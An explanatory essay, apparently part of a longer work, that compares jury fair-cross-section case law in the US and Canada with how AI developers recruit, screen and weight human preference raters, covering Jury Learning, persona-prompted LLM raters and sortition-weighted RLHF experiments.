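Smith lost because he could not prove the cause of the shortfall. Kent County had supplied jurors to its local courts first and sent the rest to the county-wide court that tried serious crimes. Most of the county's Black residents lived in Grand Rapids, and Smith argued that the city's own court had taken many of the Black jurors. But when the county reversed the order, the comparative disparity fell only from 18 to 15.1 per cent.

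Smith also blamed old addresses, the county's failure to follow up on unanswered letters, and its readiness to excuse people who claimed hardship. The Supreme Court ruled that its earlier decisions had not clearly established that such practices could support a claim. Smith needed clearly established law because he was asking a federal court to overturn a state court's ruling. The decision therefore left open whether such practices can support a claim.

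Unintended errors in a court's own system count as systematic exclusion. Hannaford-Agor and Waters describe a computer in Connecticut that read the "d" at the end of "Hartford" as a code for "deceased" and so excluded everyone in the city, which had the state's largest concentration of Black and Hispanic residents. In Kent County, a software upgrade later made the court draw names from only the first 125,000 records on a list of more than 500,000. The list was sorted by postcode, and the largest share of the county's Black residents lived in the later postcodes.

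Courts have traditionally treated low voter registration, undeliverable mail and failure to appear as outside their control. Some now expect officials to address such problems if a remedy is cheap and effective. California's Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that relying on voter rolls alone counted as systematic exclusion of Black and Hispanic people, because computers had made it practical to combine several lists. Since 2006 the federal court in Massachusetts has replaced each undeliverable summons with another sent to the same postcode.

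In the Supreme Court of Canada case *R. v. Kokopenace* (2015), a man from the Grassy Narrows First Nation in Ontario challenged his manslaughter conviction because the local jury roll included very few people who lived on reserves. The majority held that a province must make reasonable efforts to draw names at random from lists that cover a broad cross-section of society, and to deliver notices to the people it selects. A province that does this has met its duty even if some of those people choose not to take part, and the roll does not need to have any particular make-up. Two judges dissented and would have held Ontario responsible for the shortfall.

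Under *Duren*, by contrast, a defendant starts by showing the shortfall and doesn't have to show that officials were careless. The two approaches often lead to the same result, because many American judges would also say that unanswered letters are not systematic exclusion. They differ most when officials have tried hard but one of their own rules still keeps a group away. The Canadian standard is easier for officials to follow because they know in advance what they have to do, but it gives them less reason to find out why people don't reply.

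### Removing people for their views or their race

The fair cross-section rule gives little protection to people whom a judge removes for their opinions. In *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986), a judge in Arkansas had removed potential jurors who said they could never vote for the death penalty. Ardia McCree argued that the remaining jurors were more likely to find him guilty. The Supreme Court was willing to assume this but still ruled against him. It held that people are not a distinctive group if all they share is an attitude that would prevent or substantially impair their work as jurors. The court distinguished them from women and Black people because their attitude is within their control and affects their ability to do the job.

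Removing people for an attitude can still change the demographics of a jury. Suppose a group makes up 20 per cent of a venire, and a judge removes 30 per cent of the group and 10 per cent of everyone else because of their views. The group's share falls to about 16 per cent, even though the judge never considered who belonged to it.

The same court restricted peremptory strikes in *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986). The prosecutor had struck all four Black people on the venire, leaving James Batson, who was Black, with an all-white jury. The court held that striking jurors because of their race violates the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and it later extended the ban to strikes based on sex. *Batson* does not entitle a defendant to a racially mixed jury.

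Equal protection also limits how officials may fix an unrepresentative pool. The federal court in eastern Michigan once removed people who were not Black from its jury list until the Black share matched the community's. For example, if a list had 10,000 names, 1,500 of them Black, in a community that was 20 per cent Black, officials would have to delete 2,500 of the other names to match. In *United States v. Ovalle* (1998), the federal appeals court for the region struck down the policy because it denied people the chance to serve on account of their race.

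Re (2007), in *Re-Justifying the Fair Cross Section Requirement*, describes the resulting tension between a court's power to overturn a conviction because the pool had too few Black people and the rule that officials may not use race to correct the shortfall directly. Officials can still use more source lists, update addresses and write again to people who don't reply. The extra letters in Massachusetts comply with this limit because officials send them by postcode, regardless of the recipients' race.

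### What the cross-section is for

The Supreme Court has justified the rule partly by its effect on verdicts, since people with different experiences may notice different things and challenge one another's prejudices. Re cites experiments with mock juries in which racially mixed groups deliberated more thoroughly. But this reasoning seems to require more than a fair pool, as Justice William Rehnquist objected in his dissent in *Duren*. If women bring something essential to a jury, a defendant should have a right to women on the jury itself. But the court's rule allows an all-male jury from a fair pool and would overturn a conviction by an all-female jury from a pool with too few women.

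The court answers that 12 people cannot reflect every group, so a defendant can have only a fair chance of a representative jury. Re finds this unconvincing because judges could at least require a rough balance of men and women.

Public confidence is a second justification for the rule. Re cites a survey of Santa Cruz County, California, in which 67.3 per cent of residents agreed that racially diverse juries reach fairer decisions than juries of a single race. A survey of one county is slim evidence about the whole country, and public trust in a verdict does not make it correct.

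Re's own account treats jury service as a share in government, like voting. An election can be legitimate even if turnout differs between groups, as long as everyone eligible had a fair opportunity to vote. On this view, a jury system is likewise fair if every eligible person has an adequate opportunity to serve, and a shortage of one group is a sign that officials denied it that opportunity. The account explains why the rule applies only to the pool from which juries are drawn, but it fits *Duren* less easily, because women in Missouri could serve if they chose to.

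None of these accounts has much historical support. Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out in his separate opinion in *Berghuis v. Smith* (2010) that every state limited jury service to men in 1791, when the Sixth Amendment took effect. The majority in *Taylor* had accepted this, but reasoned that what counts as a fair cross-section changes with time and place.

A developer's purpose would affect how it organised its raters. If it wanted to improve each judgment by mixing perspectives, it would have to control who rates each item. If it wanted public trust, it would have to publish the pool's make-up. If it wanted equal access, it would have to give the people affected by a model a fair opportunity to become raters, even if the resulting pool did not match the population.

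### Auditing a rater pool stage by stage

A developer could copy the way the court in *Duren* located the exclusion. It would record who remained after each stage of recruitment and look for the point at which a group dropped out. Suppose people aged 60 or over make up 20 per cent of a chatbot's users, and a vendor's records show the following:

| Stage | Aged 60 or over | Under 60 | Share aged 60 or over |
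|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the advertisement | 1,800 | 8,200 | 18% |
| Applied | 120 | 880 | 12% |
| Passed the screening test | 18 | 282 | 6% |
| Still rating after a month | 15 | 235 | 6% |

The developer could see from the final share alone that older people were underrepresented. The earlier rows show that the advertisement reached nearly enough of them, that they were less likely to apply, and that the screening test then halved their share. Only 15 per cent of older applicants passed, compared with 32 per cent of younger ones. If both groups had passed at the same rate, about 36 of the 300 successful applicants would have been 60 or over. The actual number, 18, is about three standard deviations lower, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

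The developer would then have to justify the test, as the state must justify an exemption. If a strict time limit caused the difference and slower raters judged just as well, the developer could relax the limit. If older applicants failed because they misread the instructions, the developer might rewrite the instructions first and keep the test if the problem remained.

Courts that compare a jury pool with the eligible population ignore the people whom the eligibility rules exclude. A developer would have the same problem if it compared its rater pool with "qualified" applicants. It would find no shortfall, because its own test would have decided who was qualified. A developer should compare its raters with the target population and count everyone it loses during selection.

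A vendor would also need to collect demographic figures routinely. The federal court in San Diego, whose procedures the Ninth Circuit reviewed, had updated its statistics on race and sex only when a lawsuit prompted it to. It began to require regular reports after Salvador Hernandez-Estrada's challenge. A vendor could ask applicants for demographic details before the screening test and keep the answers from the people who decide whom to hire.

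For an AI company that relies on volunteers, the Canadian standard may look more realistic than a numerical one. The company would have to advertise widely, make sure invitations arrived and offer the work on terms people could accept. But it could meet that standard and still have no raters from some group. If it also published the figures for each stage, outsiders could see the gap and judge whether the company had done enough.

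### Screening raters for agreement

When a developer rejects applicants for disagreeing with its staff, as OpenAI did when hiring raters for InstructGPT, it removes people for their judgments, and a demographic audit may not reveal the effect. The Supreme Court allowed something similar in *Lockhart*.

The reasoning in *Lockhart* supports some of this screening. The judge removed people who could not carry out one of a juror's duties, and a rater who refuses to follow written instructions is similar. If a company asks which answer contains fewer factual errors and an applicant keeps choosing the funnier one, the company has good reason to reject that applicant.

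It does not support rejecting someone who follows the instructions and honestly finds a joke offensive, if the company wants to know what the public thinks. Developers could separate the two cases by testing applicants only on items with a demonstrably correct answer.

Developers have a better reason than courts to test for knowledge. Re points out that jurors gain most of the competence they need during the trial, from the evidence, the judge's instructions and their discussions. This lets courts accept almost anyone. Raters usually see only a prompt, some answers and a set of guidelines, so they have to bring their own knowledge. Someone with no medical knowledge may learn enough in a two-week trial to decide whether a doctor was negligent, but probably can't judge a chatbot's advice on drug interactions in two minutes.

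### Three raters are not a small jury

Even a perfectly matched rater pool would leave small groups out of most individual decisions. Many projects collect about three labels per item. If a group makes up 7.28 per cent of the pool, as Black people did of Kent County's eligible population, the chance that none of an item's three raters belongs to it is

0.9272³ ≈ 80 per cent

A project would need 10 raters per item for a better than even chance of including at least one member of the group, and 40 for a 95 per cent chance.

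Correcting the pool would hardly change this. If the group's share were 6 per cent instead of 7.28, it would be absent from 83 per cent of items. The difference is much clearer across a whole dataset of 10,000 items with three raters each, where the group would supply about 2,180 judgments in the matched pool and 1,800 in the other. A reward model learns from all of these, so a group can influence training without having a member on every item. Its absence does more harm when only its members would recognise the problem with an item, such as a slur that other people don't know.

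When one of the three raters belongs to the group, the other two usually do not. At least two would come from the group on only 1.5 per cent of items. If the developer records the majority's choice, the lone member can change the result only when the other two disagree. A single juror has far more power, because a jury must be unanimous to convict someone of a serious crime. Jurors also deliberate, so one person who understands a local expression can explain it to the other eleven. Raters normally work alone and never learn why others chose differently.

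A developer could let raters discuss each item, but it would pay for more of their time and get fewer independent opinions, because three people who agree after talking have given something closer to one judgment than three. Discussion could still be worthwhile for a few difficult policy questions, but hardly for hundreds of thousands of routine comparisons.

Courts can also compel people to serve, yet fewer than half of those summoned in Jackson County appeared. A company has to rely on volunteers, so an equal opportunity to become a rater will not produce equal participation.

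Finally, a jury decides one case in one place. The Supreme Court accepts that a fair cross-section in Louisiana will differ from one in Missouri, and two juries may reach different verdicts on similar facts. A chatbot isn't limited to one district, and a standard reward model scores responses the same way everywhere. If a jury pool is unfair, a court can order a new trial. The comparable remedy for a rater pool would be to collect new preference data and retrain the model, but a user in Nairobi who suspects that the pool was unrepresentative has no obvious court to ask for this.

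### Racial quotas for paid raters

The simplest way to match a pool to a population is to reserve places for each group, but in the United States this carries legal risks when the places are paid work. Section 1981, which dates from 1866, gives everyone the same right to make contracts regardless of race, and covers independent contractors as well as employees. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids most employers to discriminate by race, sex, religion or national origin. A company that turned away a qualified applicant because its quota for white raters was full could face a claim under either law, depending on whether it hired raters as employees or contractors.

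Good intentions may not be a sufficient defence. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that a contest offering grants only to businesses owned by Black women probably violated Section 1981, although its organisers wanted to correct a shortage of funding for such businesses. The Supreme Court allowed a racial quota in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), where an employer reserved half the places in a training scheme for Black workers, who had long been shut out of skilled jobs. A court might not extend that exception to a developer whose reason for a quota is to get representative data rather than to remedy past exclusion.

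Research projects often recruit paid participants by ethnicity, as the DIVE and PRISM teams did. A developer might argue that its raters are research participants too. That argument is more plausible for someone who completes a single one-hour study than for a contractor who rates answers full time under the company's instructions.

The safer methods resemble those still open to courts after *Ovalle*. A company can recruit more widely, much as the FDA's draft suggests for trials, without reserving places for anyone. It can also weight raters' answers after hiring, which changes how much each answer counts without denying anyone work because of their race.

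## Raters as jurors: the Jury Learning system

A company can decide directly which raters' opinions should count in each decision, instead of weighting raters' answers to match a population. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a classifier for toxic social media comments that works this way. Its operator fills 12 jury seats by group, for example with six men and six women, split evenly between Black, White, Hispanic and Asian jurors. The classifier predicts how raters with those traits would judge a comment and reports the jury's verdict. Like weighting, reserving seats doesn't deny anyone paid work.

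### How the classifier reaches a verdict

About 17,300 people rated the 107,620 comments in the training data, with five people rating each comment on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Gordon and colleagues treat a score of 1 (slightly toxic) or more as toxic, and by that standard two raters of the same comment disagreed about 36 per cent of the time.

Jury Learning predicts how each rater would score a comment, much as a streaming service predicts how each viewer will like a film. A standard classifier predicts only one score per comment, usually the average or majority rating. Jury Learning represents the comment, the rater and the rater's groups as three lists of numbers, which a neural network combines into a predicted score. Most raters judged only about 20 comments, so the model also learns from other members of their groups. The rater's own list records how that person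 differs from the rest of the group.

To judge a new comment, the program takes four steps:

1. It picks raters at random from the dataset to fill the seats that the operator specified.
2. It predicts each juror's score for the comment.
3. It averages the 12 scores.
4. It repeats the process for 100 juries and takes the median of their averages.

If 85 of the 100 juries have an average of 1 or more, the verdict is "toxic", and the operator can see that 15 juries would have decided differently. Taking the median of the averages reduces the effect of bad predictions about a few jurors, but it cannot correct an error that affects a whole group. Suppose the model's predicted scores for Black raters are all 0.3 points too low, and four of the 12 seats are for Black jurors. Every jury's average is then 0.1 points too low, however many juries the program draws.

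Averaging also gives extra influence to jurors with strong reactions. If three jurors rate a comment 4 and nine rate it 0, the average is 1, so the comment counts as toxic even though three-quarters of the jury saw nothing wrong with it.

### Which seats would change the verdict

An operator can ask for a counterfactual jury, which reverses the decision by changing as few seats as possible. For example, if a comment insults a group, its members might rate the comment's toxicity 1.8 on average, while everyone else would rate it 0.7. A 12-person jury with one member of the group averages (1.8 + 11 × 0.7) ÷ 12 = 0.79, so the verdict is "not toxic". The average is 0.98 with three members and 1.07 with four, so the verdict changes when three more seats go to members of the group.

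With many groups, the program searches for the new jury that minimises

sum over all groups of (new number of seats − old number of seats)²

while keeping 12 seats and moving the average across the threshold. Squaring penalises large changes to any one group. Moving two seats from one group to another costs 2² + 2² = 8, while three single-seat moves between three separate pairs of groups cost only 6. The "smallest" change can therefore involve more seats than another change that would also reverse the verdict.

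Who fills the seats can also depend on the comment. An operator might keep six seats fixed and give the other six to women when a comment carries the tag #MeToo, or to Black raters when it carries #BLM. Such a rule fails when the software doesn't recognise the subject. For example, jurors from the targeted group may be needed most when a comment uses an obscure slur, but the comment may not contain any word that triggers the rule.

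### Eighteen moderators choose their juries

Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 moderators of online communities, mostly on Discord, to see what juries people would choose. Each moderator read sample comments from an imaginary platform and allotted 12 jury seats by race, gender and political affiliation. The researchers analysed only 16 of the juries because two moderators had used the category "Other" to mean "anyone".

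"Jury Learning" compares the moderators' juries with the dataset's implicit jury, the average mix of people who had rated its comments, which was 74 per cent White. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people, or about nine seats out of 12, and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. The second ratio is so large partly because the dataset had very few non-binary raters (their share must have been below about 3 per cent).

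On average, the moderators' juries reversed 13.6 per cent of a standard classifier's decisions. Reversals were more common on divisive comments. Pairs of raters disagreed 46 per cent of the time on comments whose classification changed, compared with 37 per cent on the rest.

Some of these reversals may have occurred because the standard classifier works differently from Jury Learning, not because of the choice of jurors. The two would sometimes disagree even if the jury had the same mix of people as the dataset. Isolating the effect of the moderators' choices would have required comparing their juries with a Jury Learning jury that matched the dataset.

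### How accurate the predicted votes are

The researchers tested predictions on comments excluded from the model's training data. The table shows the average distance between predicted and actual scores on the 0-to-4 scale.

| What the model had to predict | Standard classifier | Jury Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Individual ratings, whole test set | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Individual ratings, raters who fitted the moderators' juries | 1.05 | 0.62 |
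| Individual ratings, Black raters | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Individual ratings, Asian raters | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Average rating of a comment | 0.41 | 0.27 |

An error of 0.62 is a little more than half the distance between "not toxic" and "slightly toxic". It can easily put a juror on the wrong side of the threshold, so the predicted vote of any one person is not very reliable. The standard classifier's error of 1.05 is more than that full distance, partly because the classifier predicts the same rating for everyone and must be wrong about some people whenever raters disagree.

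Most of the improvement came from learning about individuals. A version of the model given raters' groups but not their identities reduced the error from 0.90 to 0.81, only about a third of the full model's reduction to 0.61. This fits the finding of Orlikowski and colleagues that demographics are of little use in predicting how a particular person will rate a text.

The error of 0.27 for average ratings comes from 550 comments with ten raters each. If the errors for the ten raters had been independent, averaging would have reduced an error of 0.61 to about 0.2. The actual error was higher, which suggests that the model tends to misjudge some comments for many raters at once. Jury Learning had an advantage in this test because its input included which ten people had rated each comment, while the standard classifier's did not.

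### Who gets to choose the jury

Jury Learning lets the operator decide who sits on the jury, a power no court gives to one party. Gordon and colleagues defend this by arguing that a standard classifier already gives more weight to some people's opinions than to others'. A developer who downloads a dataset whose raters are 74 per cent White and trains on the majority's answers has also chosen whose opinions count, often without knowing that other raters disagreed. If the operator has to state the jury's composition, other people can examine it and object.

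"Jury Learning" acknowledges that an operator could deliberately leave out a relevant group or choose racist jurors, and that a company could blame the jury for decisions that are its own responsibility. It recommends that operators publish the jury's composition, let the public try alternatives, and hear objections, much as a court hears a lawyer's challenge to the removal of a juror. However, a judge rules on that challenge in court, while an operator would be ruling on complaints about its own choice.

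Counterfactual juries add to this problem. They help an outsider see how much a verdict depends on the jury's makeup, but they also show an operator which seats to change to get the verdict it wants. An operator could reduce the temptation by committing to a jury, or to a rule for choosing one, before it sees any verdicts.

### Seats for the people a comment targets

Ten of the 16 moderators said they had given priority to groups that the sample comments targeted. This follows the principle of affected interests, which holds that people with more at stake in a decision should have more say in it. If the insulted group in the earlier example made up 5 per cent of the community, a fair cross-section would give it only 0.6 seats on average, and the comment would usually stay up. With six seats reserved for the group, the jury's average rating would be 1.25 and the platform would remove the comment.

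The moderators gave two main reasons for favouring particular groups. Seven mentioned a group's relevant experience or knowledge, and six mentioned its marginalisation or past harm. In Coyne's terms, the first reason treats jurors as a source of evidence. An operator can check it by testing whether members of the group recognise insults that other people miss. The second is closer to a claim of authority, which accurate predictions can neither confirm nor refute.

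The operator also has to decide who is affected. People whose comments the platform removes have a stake too, and some belong to the targeted group, such as someone who quotes a slur to describe being abused. A jury chosen only for its knowledge of insults might give too little weight to the harm of silencing such people.

### Jurors who never see the case

The jurors don't read or discuss the comment being judged. The system predicts their votes, so someone who once rated 20 comments could be counted as voting on millions of others, with no chance to reconsider. Gordon and colleagues say they borrowed only two features of real juries, a group that votes and a process for selecting it. Choosing real raters by lottery to vote on each comment would remove the need for predictions, but each decision would take longer and cost more.

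Prediction is riskiest for small groups, because a model with little data on them relies more on data from other people. The test set included 1,774 Black raters but only 54 Hispanic conservative men. Filling several seats from such a small group reuses the same few people, and any errors in predicting their ratings recur in many of the 100 juries. The program does not seat groups with too few raters, which prevents the worst errors but leaves those groups out until someone collects more data.

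The good results for Black raters may not hold in other conditions. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, tested their own version of Jury Learning on five datasets. It was often among the second-best methods at predicting individual ratings, but it did much worse on the toxicity data that Gordon and colleagues had designed it for. One possible reason is that Jury Learning relies on information about individual raters, and only 40 per cent of the raters in the toxicity data appeared in both the training and test sets, compared with at least 85 per cent in the other datasets. When the researchers averaged the predictions for each comment, Jury Learning did about as well as their own model on the toxicity data.

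An operator therefore cannot safely seat a person as a juror if that person has never rated anything, even if it knows their age, race and education. To represent a missing group, the operator has to recruit some of its members and collect their ratings.

### Asking a language model to play the juror

A cheaper idea is to have a language model answer as a member of the missing group, although models were poor substitutes for real raters in the DIVE and PRISM-X studies. Xu and colleagues tried this to fill gaps in five datasets. On three of them, the best of four models beat always guessing the average rating. Adding the artificial ratings to the training data helped most for offensive comments and chatbot safety, but not for patients' views of doctors. Xu and colleagues warn that these ratings can stereotype groups and should never replace real ones.

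*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested the method on 23 open models. Each model rated texts first with no instructions about identity and then as a member of a given group. The researchers compared the spread of its answers with the ratings of real members of that group. For models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, assigning a group identity made little difference on average. But it made the match worse for some groups, especially when the models judged offensiveness. The table shows the offensiveness results on a scale from 0 to 1, where one step on the raters' five-point scale equals 0.25.

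| Group | How real members differed from the average rater | How the profile changed the models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

Women rated the comments almost exactly as the average person did, yet the models raised their ratings when told to answer as women. For Black raters, the models exaggerated a real difference by about half. Raising their ratings tended to move these models further from the human ratings, so they matched Black raters less closely with the Black profile than with no profile. The added error was equivalent to moving about 30 per cent of a model's predicted ratings one step further from the real ones.

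Larger models were no better at adopting a group's views, though the largest had only 70 billion parameters, and leading commercial models might behave differently. Models without instruction training improved for every group, so instruction training may be causing the problem. These results are evidence against replacing recruited raters with prompted models, but not directly against Jury Learning, which is trained on each juror's own ratings.

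### Juries that choose a chatbot's answer

In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) proposes a similar jury for language models. Each juror is a small reward model fitted to one person's preferences. A chatbot drafts several answers, the jurors rank them, and a voting rule picks the one the user sees. Some other work, such as *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), uses "jury" differently, for a panel of language models that grade text.

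To keep the jurors cheap, all of them use the same few scoring functions and differ only in how much weight they give to each:

juror's score for an answer = sum of (juror's weight × answer's score) over all the functions

Adding a juror then requires only a new set of weights. Freedman demonstrated this with simulated people, choosing their weights on six moral concerns, such as care, equality and respect for authority, to imitate moral views from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Twenty comparisons per person were enough to order pairs of new answers correctly about 86 to 91 per cent of the time.

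Juries from a single century usually chose the same answer under all four voting rules tested, but mixed juries did so on only one question out of three. On a question about gender equality, the mixed jury usually chose the 16th-century jury's favourite under the two rules that count first choices, and the 20th-century jury's favourite under the two that use jurors' full rankings. The simulation cannot show how often this would happen with real people, but it shows that publishing a jury's composition is not enough, because an operator could keep the same jurors and change the result by changing the voting rule.

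Freedman also addresses the problem that stored opinions go out of date. The operator would recruit new jurors at regular intervals and drop those recruited more than a set number of rounds ago. If the population's values shift by at most δ in each round, and the jury covers the last w rounds, old opinions add at most (w − 1) × δ ÷ 2 to the gap between the jury and the current population. For a jury covering five rounds, that is at most 2δ. Covering fewer rounds would keep the jury more current, but it would also make the jury smaller and its make-up more subject to chance, unless the operator recruited more people each round.

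## Choosing raters by lottery under quotas: sortition-weighted training

Jury Learning draws its jurors at random from groups that an operator picks. A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people who study a public question, discuss it and recommend what to do. Two Irish assemblies led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion. Selecting an assembly is harder than selecting jurors for Jury Learning, because the organisers want the panel to match the public on several traits at once and every volunteer to have a real chance of a seat. Choosing members by lot, usually under quotas, is called sortition, and in 2026 three researchers applied it to the raters who train language models.

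### How an assembly draws its members

Organisers first invite thousands of people at random. Only about 2 to 5 per cent usually accept, and graduates accept more often than others, so a simple draw from the volunteers would select too many graduates. Organisers therefore set quotas, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40, and a computer program draws a panel that meets all of them.

Many panels can meet the same quotas, and how a selection program chooses between them determines each volunteer's chances. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) examined data from ten assemblies. The Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits panels, had been using a program that filled seats one at a time, choosing at random from the people who seemed unlikely to cause a quota breach later. In nine of the ten pools, this left some volunteers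 with almost no chance of selection. The largest pool had 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, so an equal lottery would have given each a 6.4 per cent chance, but the program gave at least one of them 0.03 per cent or less. People with many traits that were over-represented among the volunteers tended to have the lowest chances.

Flanigan and colleagues wrote a replacement called LEXIMIN, which makes the lowest chance of selection in the pool as high as the quotas allow. If several lotteries achieve this, it picks the one with the highest second-lowest chance, and so on. In the pool of 1,727, the lowest chance rose to 2.6 per cent. Across the ten pools, the lowest chance was between 26 and 65 per cent of what an equal lottery would have given each person.

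For example, suppose 16 people volunteer for a panel of two, which must have one man and one woman, and one graduate and one non-graduate. A valid panel pairs either a graduate man with a non-graduate woman, or a graduate woman with a non-graduate man. There are nine possible panels of each kind.

| | Volunteers | Chance for each if all valid panels are equally likely | Chance for each under LEXIMIN |
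|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate men | 9 | 5.6% | 8.3% |
| Graduate women | 3 | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| Men without degrees | 3 | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| Women without degrees | 1 | 50% | 75% |

LEXIMIN picks a panel with a graduate man three times out of four. If it did so more often, each graduate woman and each man without a degree would have less than an 8.3 per cent chance of selection, which would lower the minimum. The only woman without a degree gains most, because any panel with a graduate man must also include her.

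Real pools have too many valid panels for a computer to list. LEXIMIN starts with a few, finds the fairest lottery over them, adds the panel that would improve the lottery most, and repeats until no further panel would help. The final lottery usually includes few panels. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers converted the lottery into a list of 1,000 numbered panels and drew three digits live to choose one. Volunteers could check their own chance of selection by looking up how many of the 1,000 panels included them.

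### Hard Panel and Soft Panel

*Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) uses a lottery under quotas in two ways. Hard Panel draws one panel of raters and trains the model only on their comparisons. Soft Panel keeps everyone's comparisons and weights them by each rater's chance of being drawn.

Both begin by giving each rater an equal voice. Training with direct preference optimisation assigns an error to every comparison, which is larger the less probable the model makes the rater's actual choice. If rater i made Nᵢ comparisons, that rater's average error is

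Lᵢ = (sum of the errors on rater i's comparisons) ÷ Nᵢ

Someone who judged 60 pairs then has the same total influence as someone who judged 10, so prolific raters can't dominate as they can when a developer copies or weights labels one by one. But a careless answer from the person who judged 10 pairs counts six times as much as one from the person who judged 60.

For a panel with k seats, where πᵢ is rater i's chance of being drawn, training tries to minimise one of these:

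Hard Panel error = (sum of Lᵢ over the members of the panel) ÷ k

Soft Panel error = (sum of πᵢ × Lᵢ over all raters) ÷ k

The Soft Panel error is exactly the average of the Hard Panel error over all possible draws, because rater i would sit on a share πᵢ of the panels if the developer repeated the lottery many times. The chances πᵢ add up to k because every panel has k members, so dividing them by k gives weights that sum to 1. The equality between the two errors holds for one given model. Soft Panel does not necessarily produce the average of the models that different panels would have trained, because training fits each panel separately.

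With a single trait, Soft Panel turns out to be familiar. Take the earlier pool of 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates, from a population that is half graduates. A panel of ten needs five of each, so

chance for each graduate = 5 ÷ 80 = 0.0625

chance for each non-graduate = 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25

The post-stratification weights for this pool, 0.625 and 2.5, were ten times as large as Soft Panel's, but the ratio is 4 to 1 in both cases, and a weighted average depends only on the ratio. Soft Panel would therefore estimate support for answer A at 55 per cent, the same as post-stratification, and by Kish's formula the pool would again be equivalent to a random sample of 64 people.

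Hard Panel would also average 55 per cent over many draws, but a single panel of ten would typically miss that figure by about 14 percentage points. A larger panel would reduce the error, but the pool runs out of non-graduates at 40 seats, so Hard Panel has to discard at least 60 of the 100 raters.

An assembly accepts such a loss because only a limited number of people can deliberate together. A developer that has already paid for everyone's comparisons has no such limit and would need another reason to discard most of them. The lottery makes more sense before rating begins, when a developer could recruit volunteers, draw a panel and spend its whole budget on that panel. In the United States, however, racial quotas for paid work carry legal risks.

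### Why the weights rise with the chance of selection

Horvitz and Thompson divide each answer by the person's chance of selection, so people who were likely to be chosen count for less. Soft Panel multiplies by the chance of selection in a different draw, so people who are likely to be chosen in that draw count for more. Because the draws differ, the two methods don't contradict each other.

Suppose the population in the example has 500 graduates and 500 non-graduates. The 80 graduates in the pool are 16 per cent of all graduates, and the 20 non-graduates are 4 per cent of all non-graduates. If those figures were known chances of entering the pool, Horvitz and Thompson's weights would be 1/0.16 = 6.25 for graduates and 1/0.04 = 25 for non-graduates, which is the same 4 to 1 ratio.

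Soft Panel uses the chance of a further draw, from the pool to the panel. The quotas tilt that draw towards non-graduates precisely because few of them entered the pool. Multiplying the two stages gives

graduates: 0.16 × 0.0625 = 0.01

non-graduates: 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01

Everyone in the population thus has the same 1 per cent chance of reaching the panel, provided that members of the same group were equally likely to volunteer. A developer who misapplied the older rule and divided by Soft Panel's chances would make the imbalance much worse, giving graduates 94 per cent of the total weight.

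### The experiment on PRISM's raters

PRISM records its raters' demographics, which few preference datasets do, so the researchers could test both schemes on it after the fact. They set quotas on seven attributes to match American adults and used LEXIMIN to fill 145 seats. Each quota had a tolerance of 10 per cent, so a group with a quota of half the seats could take 45 to 55 per cent of them.

They trained versions of Meta's Llama with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and scored them against a public "constitution" that about 1,000 Americans had helped to write. Each of its 75 clauses is a rule about how an AI model should behave. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause, then ranked the models' answers to each question five times by how well they followed the clause. The table gives the results for the largest models.

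| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Average number of the other four models beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's census-matched American sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons, the Hard Panel model beat the unweighted one 61.8 per cent of the time, while the Soft Panel model did so only 52 per cent of the time (interval 50.6 to 53.4). The order was the same at all three model sizes, and Soft Panel's lead over unweighted training grew from 0.04 in the smallest model to 0.08 in the largest.

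Hard Panel's lead over unweighted training was about seven times as large as Soft Panel's, which is puzzling because Soft Panel minimises the average of what Hard Panel minimises. Better demographic proportions are unlikely to explain the gap, since both schemes have the same proportions on average.

Luck is one possible explanation, because the researchers drew only one panel of 145 people, and another might have done better or worse. The narrow interval for Soft Panel reflects uncertainty in GPT-5.2's rankings, so it would not show how much results vary between panels.

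Repetition is another possible explanation. Every model received the same number of training updates, which meant two passes through the full dataset but about 20 through Hard Panel's smaller one. Both models trained on small datasets beat both models trained on the large one, as one would expect if repetition helped. To test this, the researchers retrained the two small-data models for fewer steps, until their parameters had moved about as far as those of the others. The order stayed the same and the gaps shrank slightly, but Hard Panel still made about 12 passes through its data. Training a model on 145 raters drawn without quotas would have separated the effect of the quotas from the effect of a small dataset, but none of the five models was trained that way.

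Sana and colleagues later added a second preference dataset and tried other panel sizes and weights. They concluded that the correction is useful, but that its usefulness depends on the dataset. Hard Panel gave the strongest result on PRISM, while Soft Panel was more competitive where drawing a panel meant discarding much higher-quality data.

### An American panel with few Americans

No group's share of the panel was more than 4.4 percentage points from its target for the United States, but only 56 of the 145 members came from PRISM's American study. Of the rest, 27 were from Britain and 62 from elsewhere. The researchers allowed this because PRISM had too few Americans to choose from. A British pensioner could therefore fill a place meant to represent American pensioners, although the two may expect different things of a chatbot that discusses guns or health insurance.

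This also makes the results harder to interpret. PRISM's sample of 230 actual Americans came second, though it might have been expected to come first if resemblance to the American public raised the scores. That sample matched the census on only three traits, compared with the panel's seven, so the panel's closer matching could have outweighed the difference in nationality, but the experiment does not show whether it did.

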